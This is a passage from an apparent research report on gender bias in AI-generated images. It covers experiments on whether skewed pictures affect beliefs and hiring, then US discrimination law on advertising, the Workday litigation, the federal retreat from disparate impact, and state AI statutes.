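Stereotypical pictures did not increase the bias in Study 1, but a small effect is still possible because the 95% interval for the most stereotypical set includes increases of up to 0.16 standard deviations. Pictures that contradicted the stereotype reduced the bias by 0.29 standard deviations in the same study. In Study 2, they reduced it by 0.21 standard deviations compared with people who took only the test, a barely significant difference (p = 0.049). The difference from people who saw objects was not significant.

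In Study 3 the effect disappeared. Sim and colleagues note that they ran this study in February 2025, soon after the presidential inauguration, when participants may have felt overwhelmed by news about diversity and AI. The original effect is at least as likely to have been small or partly due to chance.

Sim and colleagues suggest that a few stereotypical pictures may add little to a bias people already have. Their test was also less directly related to the pictures, since it measured a general association between men and brilliance, while Glickman and Sharot, and Guilbeault and colleagues, asked about the occupations participants had just seen. Images seem to change people's answers about who does a particular job more easily than their broader ideas about women.

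The fully stereotypical, balanced and counter-stereotypical sets had different effects in Study 1, but each contained 24 women and 24 men, so a pooled composition ratio would be 1.0 for all three.

In Studies 1 and 2, frequent users of image generators expressed more sexist beliefs than occasional users. Repeated exposure could explain this, but so could other differences between the two groups.

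Participants in Study 3 also chose which policy an image generator should follow. The largest group, 44%, wanted it to reflect the real gender split in each profession, 32.4% wanted equal numbers, and 18.3% said it didn't matter. Only 4% chose the counter-stereotypical option, and 1.3% wanted the disparities exaggerated. Users are therefore as divided as auditors about the right benchmark. The 4% figure may not reflect support for the counter-stereotypical pictures in the experiment, because the option described showing more women than men to reduce inequality, whereas the pictures also replaced female nurses with male ones.

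### From beliefs to decisions

*Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms* (Vlasceanu and Amodio, 2022) tested whether skewed image search results affect people's beliefs about who does a job and their choices in a simulated hiring task. The 130 US participants were given four occupations that few Americans know, chandler, draper, peruker (wigmaker) and lapidary. They guessed whether a man or a woman was more likely to do each job, and mostly chose a man. They then saw simulated image search results, which showed nine men for every woman for some of the jobs and equal numbers for the others. Afterwards they guessed again, and chose between a male and a female applicant for each job.

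After seeing balanced results, participants said a woman was more likely to do the job 58% of the time, compared with 31% after seeing male-dominated results. They were also about 25 percentage points more likely to hire a woman. In a statistical analysis, the change in beliefs about who does the job accounted for about two-thirds of this hiring difference. That share is less certain than the hiring effect, because Vlasceanu and Amodio assigned the images at random but not the beliefs. Participants had also stated their beliefs just before choosing whom to hire, and may have wanted to be consistent.

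The male-dominated images did not significantly change the initial assumption that these workers were men. Most of the change came from the balanced images, which reversed that assumption. Similarly, in Study 1 of Sim and colleagues, stereotypical pictures left an existing bias roughly unchanged. In a further experiment with 137 people, however, Vlasceanu and Amodio found that male-dominated images strengthened the assumption, so the evidence on this point is mixed.

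If a skewed image strengthens a recruiter's assumption about women, there is a better case for blaming the image when a woman loses a job. If the image leaves the assumption unchanged, she might have lost the job anyway. A different image might have helped her, but the skewed one did not cause the loss.

The choice of occupations probably made the effect larger than it would be for familiar jobs. Someone who has never heard of a peruker has little besides the pictures to judge by, while most people already have an idea of who becomes a nurse or an engineer. Participants also had very little reason to prefer either applicant, whereas a real recruiter would know the applicants' qualifications.

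How women look in images may matter as well as how many appear. In a preregistered experiment with 459 people, *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* found that searching Google for images of occupations increased age-related gender bias in participants' beliefs and hiring preferences. Chakraborty and colleagues found that generated women looked younger than generated men in nearly every combination of occupation and generator. If generated images affect recruiters as search results affected the participants, this age gap could hurt women in senior jobs even when a generator draws equal numbers of women and men.

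Only one of the experiments combined generated images with decisions about job applicants. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) asked 570 US adults to evaluate applicants for a job as a customer success associate. Some profiles had ordinary photographs, retouched photographs or generated faces, depending on the participant's group. These were mixed with twelve profiles that had photographs of real people and were the same for everyone.

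The participants who saw generated faces advanced 72.5% of those twelve candidates to an interview, compared with 77.4% among participants who saw ordinary photographs. They also rated the candidates as less trustworthy. Retouched photographs had no such effect.

Alvero and colleagues deliberately picked very attractive generated faces, rated 5.75 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.99 for the ordinary photographs. They caution that typical output might not have the same effect. The generated faces also looked more polished and had a different demographic mix, so the experiment can't establish that attractiveness was the cause.

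The result shows that generated images can affect decisions about other people, but it isn't evidence of a disparate impact on women, because the study compared participants who saw different images, not the success of female and male candidates. There is some reason to suspect a gender gap, because automated ratings placed 37% of the faces generated from prompts for women above the median professional fashion model, compared with 23% of all generated faces. An experiment to test for such a gap would have to compare how much the images harm female and male candidates.

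Biased text can also influence career advice. In *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), people wrote essays recommending an occupation for the subject of a biography. They recommended a stereotypical occupation in 71.4% of essays written with help from a chatbot set up to be gender-biased, compared with 39% with a neutral chatbot and 45% in a control group. For female subjects, stereotypically female recommendations rose from 15% with the neutral chatbot to 70% with the biased one. The participants wrote the final text themselves, so the chatbot influenced their judgment. But it helped them while they were writing the advice, which is a much more direct influence on the decision than a picture someone saw earlier.

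All the hiring choices in these experiments were hypothetical, and participants usually made them within minutes of seeing the images. In real hiring, the effect of one picture of a male engineer may fade before a recruiter makes a decision, but seeing hundreds of similar pictures could strengthen it. Glickman and Sharot found some support for a cumulative effect in another task, where people judged whether groups of faces looked happy or sad alongside an AI that leaned towards "sad". The share of groups that participants themselves called sad rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last.

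People's scores on implicit tests correlate only weakly with how they behave, so these tests can't show whether beliefs affect decisions. Sim and colleagues leave open whether biased images affect hiring. To find out, researchers would need to follow real employers, for example by varying the pictures in recruiters' training materials and comparing whom they later interview.

### When a fairness score misses the outcome

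Checking that a system's output is equally good for every group is not always a substitute for studying decisions, as Zollo and colleagues show using text and racial groups instead of images and gender. They had a language model write 250 résumés for a social work job, then made four copies of each with names typical of White, Black, Asian and Hispanic applicants. Five small language models summarised the résumés. The researchers scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures how much of a reference summary's wording a new summary reproduces.

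Each model's average scores for the four groups were within 0.02 of one another. Llama-2-7B had the highest average, so a developer could have chosen it as both the best model and a fair one. But another language model, simulating a hiring manager with Llama's summaries, selected White applicants for interviews about five percentage points more often than Black or Hispanic applicants with identical résumés. The largest gap with Gemma-2's summaries was under two percentage points.

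The score can be misleading. In one pair of summaries, the one for "Diego Hernandez" scored 0.42 and the one for "John Harris" scored 0.33, but the simulated manager rejected Hernandez and interviewed Harris, whose summary was longer and more positive. When Zollo and colleagues compared the summaries' tone, length and references to reliability and emotional intelligence, the models with larger interview gaps also did worse on these measures.

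When Llama summarised résumés without names and the names were added afterwards, the manager showed much less bias, which suggests that most of the gap came from the summaries.

The experiment used models with only 2 to 7 billion parameters, and no human made any of the decisions. Zollo and colleagues present it as an illustration, not a realistic estimate of discrimination in hiring. It does show that equal scores don't guarantee equal selection rates. A count of women in generated pictures is an even less direct guide to selection rates, since a résumé summary at least describes the applicant.

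A large disparity in output can also be misleading, because it may have little effect on viewers. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* cites research showing that disparities in AI portrayals don't reliably predict how those portrayals shape beliefs or reinforce stereotypes, because viewers differ in their existing attitudes.

### Harm without a decision

The lack of evidence about hiring weakens the claim that skewed images cause allocative harm, but not the claim that a degrading or stereotyped picture is harmful in itself.

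Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan (2024), in *I don't see myself represented here at all*, interviewed 14 Stable Diffusion users of different genders and nationalities while showing them pictures meant to show people like them. A woman from Bangladesh saw the results for "a person from Bangladesh" and asked whether the prompt had been "man". A woman from Venezuela learned that 8 of the 50 pictures of Venezuelan women were black squares because the software had classified them as too sexual to display. She was too angry to talk for the first few minutes of the task. A nonbinary participant described the pictures of nonbinary people as "women-lite".

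In a separate exercise, 133 crowdworkers ranked pictures of "a person" by how closely they matched their expectations. Software rated one picture the third most typical of the 50, but 39 of the 74 people who ranked it put it last. This shows that the generator's pictures differed from what these people expected, but that mismatch isn't necessarily harmful.

The interviews are better evidence of harm because people described being hurt by pictures of their own group. That harm doesn't depend on an employer or lender acting on the pictures. Ghosh and colleagues accept that their sample is too small to generalise from. Participants also viewed 50 pictures of their own group in a row, which is unusual, so ordinary use might provoke weaker reactions.

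Distress is only part of representational harm, since a group's standing in society can suffer even if nobody who sees a skewed image is upset by it. Neither interviews nor a test of hiring decisions can measure that loss of standing.

*Aspirational Affordances of AI* bases its argument about aspirational harm on the psychological concept of an affordance, an action that the environment makes possible for a particular person. Stairs afford climbing to someone who can walk up them but not to someone in a wheelchair. Similarly, a picture of a female engineer might make engineering seem achievable to one girl and have no effect on another who lacks money or encouragement. Images can influence which futures come to mind easily, and people tend to judge those futures as more likely.

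The paper gives reasons to worry more about AI than about older media. A chatbot's personalised answers are private, so they are harder for others to criticise than an advertisement that everyone has seen. A few companies also control the systems that produce a growing share of this material. These are reasons to investigate, but the paper supports them with philosophical argument and case studies. It does not include an experiment testing whether generated images change what people aspire to.

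Skewed images could lead to unequal opportunities without any employer making a biased decision. If images discourage women from applying for engineering jobs, a company could hire the same proportion of its female and male applicants and still employ very few women. In *Dothard*, the possible deterrent was a written rule. To show that images deter applicants too, researchers would have to track what people saw and which jobs they later applied for.

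## Which US laws could reach a gender-biased image?

No federal statute forbids biased depictions in general. Even if researchers showed that pictures of male engineers deter women from applying for jobs, a woman who wanted to sue would need a law that covered whoever made or used the pictures. The discrimination statutes regulate employers, landlords, lenders and some similar bodies, so a picture that is lawful on a lecture slide may be unlawful in a job advertisement. US law comes closest to judging depictions in its rules on advertising, under which courts ask what message a reader would take from an advertisement.

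### How a picture comes under a statute

Title VII covers employment agencies, unions, training programmes and employers with at least 15 employees. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 mainly covers selling, renting and financing homes, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects people who apply for credit. None of the three statutes normally applies when someone asks an image generator for "a photo of an engineer" and every picture shows a man, because that person isn't applying to the provider for a job, a home or a loan.

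A user who gets worse service because of sex has little federal protection either. The 1964 Act's rules for hotels, restaurants and similar businesses cover race, color, religion and national origin, but not sex. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act requires businesses to treat customers equally regardless of sex, though a claimant generally has to prove intentional discrimination. Such a claim would be weak against a generator that draws few female engineers for every user.

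The legal position changes when an employer puts generated pictures of engineers in a job advertisement, a landlord puts generated pictures of tenants in a brochure, or a lender promotes business loans with generated pictures of male shop owners. Lending regulations have long restricted marketing that discourages protected groups from applying.

A picture can also serve as evidence. If a hiring manager prompted an image generator to show only men on the company's careers page, a rejected woman could cite the prompt as a sign of motive, much as Ann Hopkins cited the partners' comments about her. The rejected woman would still have to connect the prompt to her rejection.

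Pictures in a workplace can contribute to a violation even when nobody loses a job. In *Robinson v. Jacksonville Shipyards* (1991), a federal trial court in Florida found that pictures of naked women around a shipyard helped create a hostile working environment for a female welder. Generated pictures could do the same. A hostile-environment claim concerns an employee's working conditions, so it wouldn't help someone who came across the same pictures online.

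### Whether a provider answers for its customers

Image providers could argue that they only supply software and that any discrimination is their customers' doing. Workday made that argument in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), a lawsuit over its hiring tools. Judge Rita Lin of the federal court for the Northern District of California rejected it at an early stage, when a court assumes that a plaintiff's factual allegations are true.

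Derek Mobley alleged that Workday's tools decided which applicants could advance. He said he was rejected for one job less than an hour after applying at 12:55 a.m. Title VII defines an employer to include an employer's agent, and Judge Lin reasoned that companies can't escape liability by handing a traditional function such as hiring to someone else. She therefore let Mobley pursue his disparate-impact claims on the theory that Workday was its customers' agent, but rejected his alternative theory that Workday was an employment agency.

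In November 2025, Mobley asked to add three plaintiffs and claims of sex discrimination to the case, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. In June 2026, Lin let claims under California's employment law go ahead because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designed and ran its tools from its California headquarters. She also held that a vendor can be liable under that law for its own conduct without its customers first being found liable. Claims on behalf of women, Black applicants and people over 40 remained, according to Sellers (2026) in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology considers only qualifications.

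The age claims have gone furthest. The court's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025) order provisionally allowed applicants to pursue them as a group. In March 2026, Lin rejected Workday's argument that federal age-discrimination law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, HR Dive (2026) reported. In July, the court refused to let Workday appeal that point early, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

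Workday is now trying to break up the group. On 10 November 2026, it asked Lin to end the collective age claim, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday argues that:

- its customers made all the hiring decisions;
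- the challenged features came from two companies, used different training data, and work only when a customer switches them on;
- for most of the people who joined, no evidence shows that its AI scored or screened them;
- the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age and declined to give an opinion on causation.

Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and at nearly 500 that hadn't. That comparison is weaker than it looks because people join a lawsuit like this after employers turn them down, so their accounts will consist mostly of rejections whether or not the software was running. A useful comparison would use all applicants' selection rates with the features on and off. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. So far, no court has found that Workday's tools discriminate.

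*Mobley* gives image providers some reason for concern, mainly if they move into hiring. The agency theory rests on the allegation that employers let Workday do part of the selecting. A company that buys a picture of an engineer for its careers page hasn't delegated any hiring to the provider. That would change if the provider sold a recruiting product that wrote the advertisements, drew the pictures and screened the replies.

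### Advertisements for jobs and homes

Two federal provisions deal with advertising directly. Section 704(b) of Title VII forbids covered employers to publish job advertisements "indicating any preference, limitation, specification, or discrimination" based on sex or another protected trait, with an exception for jobs that genuinely require one sex. Section 3604(c) of the Fair Housing Act forbids housing advertisements that indicate such a preference. Congress added sex to that law's protected traits in 1974.

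The leading decision about pictures concerned race. In 1989, four Black people looking for homes in the New York area and a fair-housing group sued the New York Times. They alleged that for twenty years the newspaper's property advertisements had shown thousands of models, virtually none of them Black, and that the few Black figures mostly appeared as doormen, maintenance workers, entertainers, athletes, small children or cartoon characters.

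The newspaper asked the courts to throw out the case, suggesting that the law covered only blatant messages, such as an advertisement showing a burning cross or a swastika. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed in *Ragin v. New York Times Company* (1991). It held that an advertisement breaks the law if it suggests to an ordinary reader that the seller or landlord prefers one race or doesn't want another. That includes an advertisement that would discourage an ordinary reader of a particular race from answering it.

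The plaintiff doesn't have to prove the advertiser's intent, though it may help to explain the message, or calculate how many Black readers the pictures turned away. The test therefore matches neither disparate treatment nor disparate impact. In the same year another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, ruled for the newspaper in *Housing Opportunities Made Equal Inc v. Cincinnati Enquirer Inc*, but recognised that either an intent to discriminate or an ordinary reader's interpretation can establish a violation.

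Under this test, numbers matter only for the message an ordinary reader would take from them. The Second Circuit wrote that such a reader "does not apply a mechanical test" to each use of a model. An advertisement showing one white couple that ran two or three times would be lawful unless there was other evidence of a racial message. A housing complex that advertised several times a week for a year, showing many white residents and Black doormen, would have trouble defending itself. A large campaign gives the advertiser more chances to include everyone, so leaving a group out sends a stronger message.

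This differs from a count metric. Suppose an employer's careers page shows ten generated pictures of its engineering department, in which five men operate machinery and five women bring them coffee. The composition ratio is a perfect 1.0, but an ordinary reader could conclude that the company wants male engineers. A small advertisement picturing one male engineer includes no women, but it suggests very little about whom the company will hire.

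*Ragin* interpreted the housing provision, so it doesn't settle how courts would read pictures in job advertisements, but section 704(b) is worded similarly enough to make the same approach plausible. The court also cited a federal housing regulation then in force. Under that regulation, models in display campaigns should reasonably represent the metropolitan area's majority and minority groups and "both sexes", and should appear in "an equal social setting". In auditors' terms, the regulation combined a count, a benchmark and a rendering standard. The Times argued that the word "should" made the regulation only advisory, and the court didn't decide the point.

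The court sided with the newspaper on one issue, holding that liability can't rest on combining advertisements from different advertisers, even though the whole twenty-year pattern might have been "a powerful engine for housing segregation". As evidence, most audits of image generators have the same problem, because they combine thousands of pictures that would ordinarily go to different users, each of whom might publish one or two. To bring a claim under these provisions, a plaintiff would need the pictures that a particular employer or landlord published.

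The Times also warned that the law would lead to racial quotas in advertising. The court replied that the quota debate is mainly about competition for opportunities such as jobs and university places. It called advertising a "make-up-your-own world" in which the advertiser chooses everything from the weather to the models' hair color. Since advertisers already cast by race, the court saw little danger in expecting them to include a Black model when leaving one out would suggest a racial preference.

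That answer left out the models, who were competing for paid work. When an employer asks an image generator for a female engineer, nobody gets or loses a modelling job, so the court's reasoning fits a generated picture better than it fitted the photographs in the case. An employer that adds women to its generated advertisements to avoid signalling a preference for men has a good argument that this differs from adding women to a shortlist.

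The *Ragin* plaintiffs wanted compensation for emotional injury as well as an end to the advertisements. The court worried that any reader of a different race from the models could claim to have felt insulted, but it trusted judges to keep awards reasonable. So the law can treat the insult in a picture as an injury, which is close to recognising representational harm, but it does so here only because the picture advertises a home.

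In a later case that went to trial, the court found that the Harry Macklowe Real Estate Company's apartment advertisements in the Times broke the law because they showed only white models. The Second Circuit affirmed that judgment in part and reversed it in part in *Ragin, Jr. v. The Harry Macklowe Real Estate Co* (1993).

### Free speech

The Times also argued that the First Amendment protected its advertisements. The Second Circuit rejected this argument, relying on *Pittsburgh Press Co. v. Human Relations Commission* (1973), a Supreme Court case about sex discrimination. Pittsburgh had outlawed sex discrimination in employment and advertisements that indicated it, and the Pittsburgh Press was printing help-wanted advertisements in separate columns for men and women. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not protect the columns because the hiring they promoted was illegal.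 The Second Circuit applied the same reasoning to housing advertisements that indicate a racial preference.

This reasoning covers only a small share of generated pictures. A book cover, a magazine illustration or a student's slide doesn't advertise an illegal transaction, even if every surgeon in it is a man. A law that required image generators to draw equal numbers of women and men for all neutral prompts would regulate those pictures too. The government couldn't defend such a law just by citing the ban on discriminatory hiring, and the law would probably face a much harder constitutional challenge.

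The newspaper had also argued that it couldn't be expected to monitor its advertisers. The court was not persuaded, because the Times already checked advertisements for bad taste, personal attacks and fortune-telling. Image providers similarly screen prompts and pictures for sexual and violent content. A court might not accept that checking job and housing advertisements would be too burdensome, but requiring a provider to balance everything it generates would be a much larger demand.

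### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Unlike the advertising rules, most discrimination claims about software depend on disparate impact. Over about eighteen months, the federal government has withdrawn much of its support for those claims.

| Date | Body | Action |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | White House | Directed federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact in civil rights enforcement |
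| June 2026 | Justice Department | Advised that the EEOC's approach to disparate impact under Title VII is unconstitutional |
| July 2026 | Education Department | Removed disparate-impact provisions from its rules on race and national origin in schools |
| August 2026 | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Gave up discrimination cases based on disparate impact |
| October 2026 | EEOC | Had sent its withdrawal of the Uniform Guidelines to the White House for review |

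The change has already affected guidance on AI. When the EEOC supported Mobley earlier in his case, it cited its own guidance on judging the adverse impact of employment software. It later deleted that guidance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

The Office of Legal Counsel makes the government's case most fully in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). Its central argument is that the doctrine pushes employers to discriminate, because nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another and an employer that fears a lawsuit has a reason to adjust its decisions to reach an acceptable racial balance. The office's example is New Haven's decision to discard its firefighters' exam results. The office also argues that since the Constitution doesn't let the government discriminate by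 race, the government can't pressure private employers to do it either. The Justice Department repeated the point about pressure on employers when it announced the opinion.

The Office of Legal Counsel didn't ask for the statute to be struck down. It proposed to read it more narrowly, in three ways.

1. An employer would need to show only that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose, and courts would presume that requirements such as aptitude tests and background checks are job related.
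2. A plaintiff would have to show, from the first court filing onwards, that the particular practice caused the disparity.
3. A plaintiff would need specific evidence of an available alternative that is equally effective and has less disparate impact.

On this reading, disparate impact covers only practices that reflect a "significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". It would become a way to prove disparate treatment rather than a separate basis for liability.

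The first change is the hardest to reconcile with the law's text and history. The statute requires a practice to be "consistent with business necessity", which sounds stricter than requiring it to be convenient or helpful. In *Griggs*, Duke Power lost over requirements that included aptitude tests, despite the finding that it had no discriminatory purpose. The opinion acknowledges both *Griggs* and the 1991 Act.

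The demand for specific causation has firmer support. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), non-white workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery relied on the high share of non-white workers in cannery jobs and their low share in other jobs. The Supreme Court held that this comparison wasn't enough and that the workers had to identify the practice responsible. The 1991 Act reversed the decision's rule on who must prove business necessity but kept the requirement to identify a practice. A composition ratio describes who appears in the pictures, much as the workers' figures described who held the jobs, so even under the traditional doctrine it couldn't support a claim by itself.

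Defenders of disparate impact argue that barriers can exclude people without anyone admitting a motive. When the Education Department rescinded its disparate impact rules, 60 civil rights and education groups responded that discrimination isn't always explicit and that courts have recognised the standard for decades. Michael Pillera of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law said an unnecessary barrier can have essentially the same effect as explicit exclusion. The department said the old rules had forced schools into racial balancing. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported both sides' statements. The FTC gave a similar reason for abandoning disparate impact in discrimination cases and added that such cases exceed its authority, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

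AI sharpens the disagreement. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democratic appointee on the EEOC, objected to the commission's new enforcement plan because employers increasingly use AI tools that can contain "inherent biases". Software can disadvantage women without anyone intending it, so a doctrine limited to likely intent would miss many of the cases that concern her. The government's worry also applies to AI, because a developer might respond to a disparity by changing individual results according to sex.

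None of these changes repeals Title VII. The Justice Department's opinion binds federal agencies but is not a court ruling, as National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) explains. Private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims, so an employer that relaxed its checks because of the opinion could still lose in court. Lin's June ruling in *Mobley*, thirteen days after the opinion, left most of the plaintiffs' claims in place. Some former agency leaders called the opinion a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026).

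The EEOC also plans to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule. Its published schedule projected a final withdrawal in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, but no final rule had been reported by early December. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) notes that the withdrawal wouldn't change how other agencies apply the Guidelines, and that a separate plan to end the Guidelines' record-keeping requirements still has to go through public comment.

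Withdrawing the Guidelines would remove the EEOC's official method for proving that a test is job related, but employers would still have to prove it when a plaintiff showed a disparate impact. Courts may continue to find the Guidelines' principles persuasive. An auditor who applies the four-fifths rule to pictures may soon be using a threshold that the EEOC has withdrawn.

### State laws on AI

States differ on whether their laws target discriminatory effects or intent. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. Under the act, a disparate impact alone isn't enough to prove that intent.

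Colorado's 2024 AI law took the opposite approach and defined algorithmic discrimination to include unlawful differential impact as well as treatment. The version that HR Dive described in March 2026 was due to take effect at the end of June, after an earlier postponement. It would require employers using high-risk AI to take "reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination. It defined high-risk systems as those that make, or substantially help make, important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing.

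Neither approach reaches a generator just because it draws too few women. The Texas law applies beyond hiring software, but it requires intent, which a skewed count doesn't prove. Colorado's definition of discrimination included effects, but an ordinary picture doesn't help decide who gets a job or a loan. A hidden instruction to draw executives as men would be better evidence of intent in Texas, though the state would still have to show that existing law prohibited the discrimination.

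Other rules focus on employers. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, effective October 2026, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). New York City requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools, with penalties of up to $1,500 a day for each violation. Those audits compare selection rates by sex and race, which an audit of pictures can't measure.

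### Proposals for reform

Some scholars want to adapt discrimination law to AI. In a 2021 article, Alice Xiang, a lawyer who studies AI ethics, pointed out that most technical methods for reducing bias use protected traits or substitutes for them, while US law favors decisions that ignore those traits. She proposed causal reasoning as common ground between lawyers and engineers. It could help with hiring software by separating discrimination from other reasons for a gap in hiring. It would help less with image generators, where causation is seldom the obstacle.

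In a handbook chapter on generative discrimination, Philipp Hacker, Brent Mittelstadt, Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius and Sandra Wachter distinguish demeaning or abusive outputs from unbalanced ones, such as pictures that mostly show white men in important jobs. One such picture may look harmless, but thousands together can have a discriminatory effect. They propose making both providers and the organisations that use their systems liable for discriminatory output, and making testing and audits compulsory. A duty to test a system as a whole would cover the cumulative patterns that the court in *Ragin* excluded when it refused to combine different advertisers' pictures. In the United States, a duty to correct those patterns would face the free-speech limits on rules that go beyond illegal transactions.

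Like US law, European law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination, but it draws the boundary between them differently. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected trait, and a claimant doesn't have to prove a motive. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage without a proportionate justification. A public statement can count as direct discrimination even without an identifiable victim. In the *Feryn* case of 2008, the EU's Court of Justice held that a Belgian company had discriminated directly when its director announced that it wouldn't hire people of certain ethnic origins. But the EU directive on equal treatment of women and men in goods and services expressly excludes the content of media and advertising, so it offers little help against a gender-biased image.
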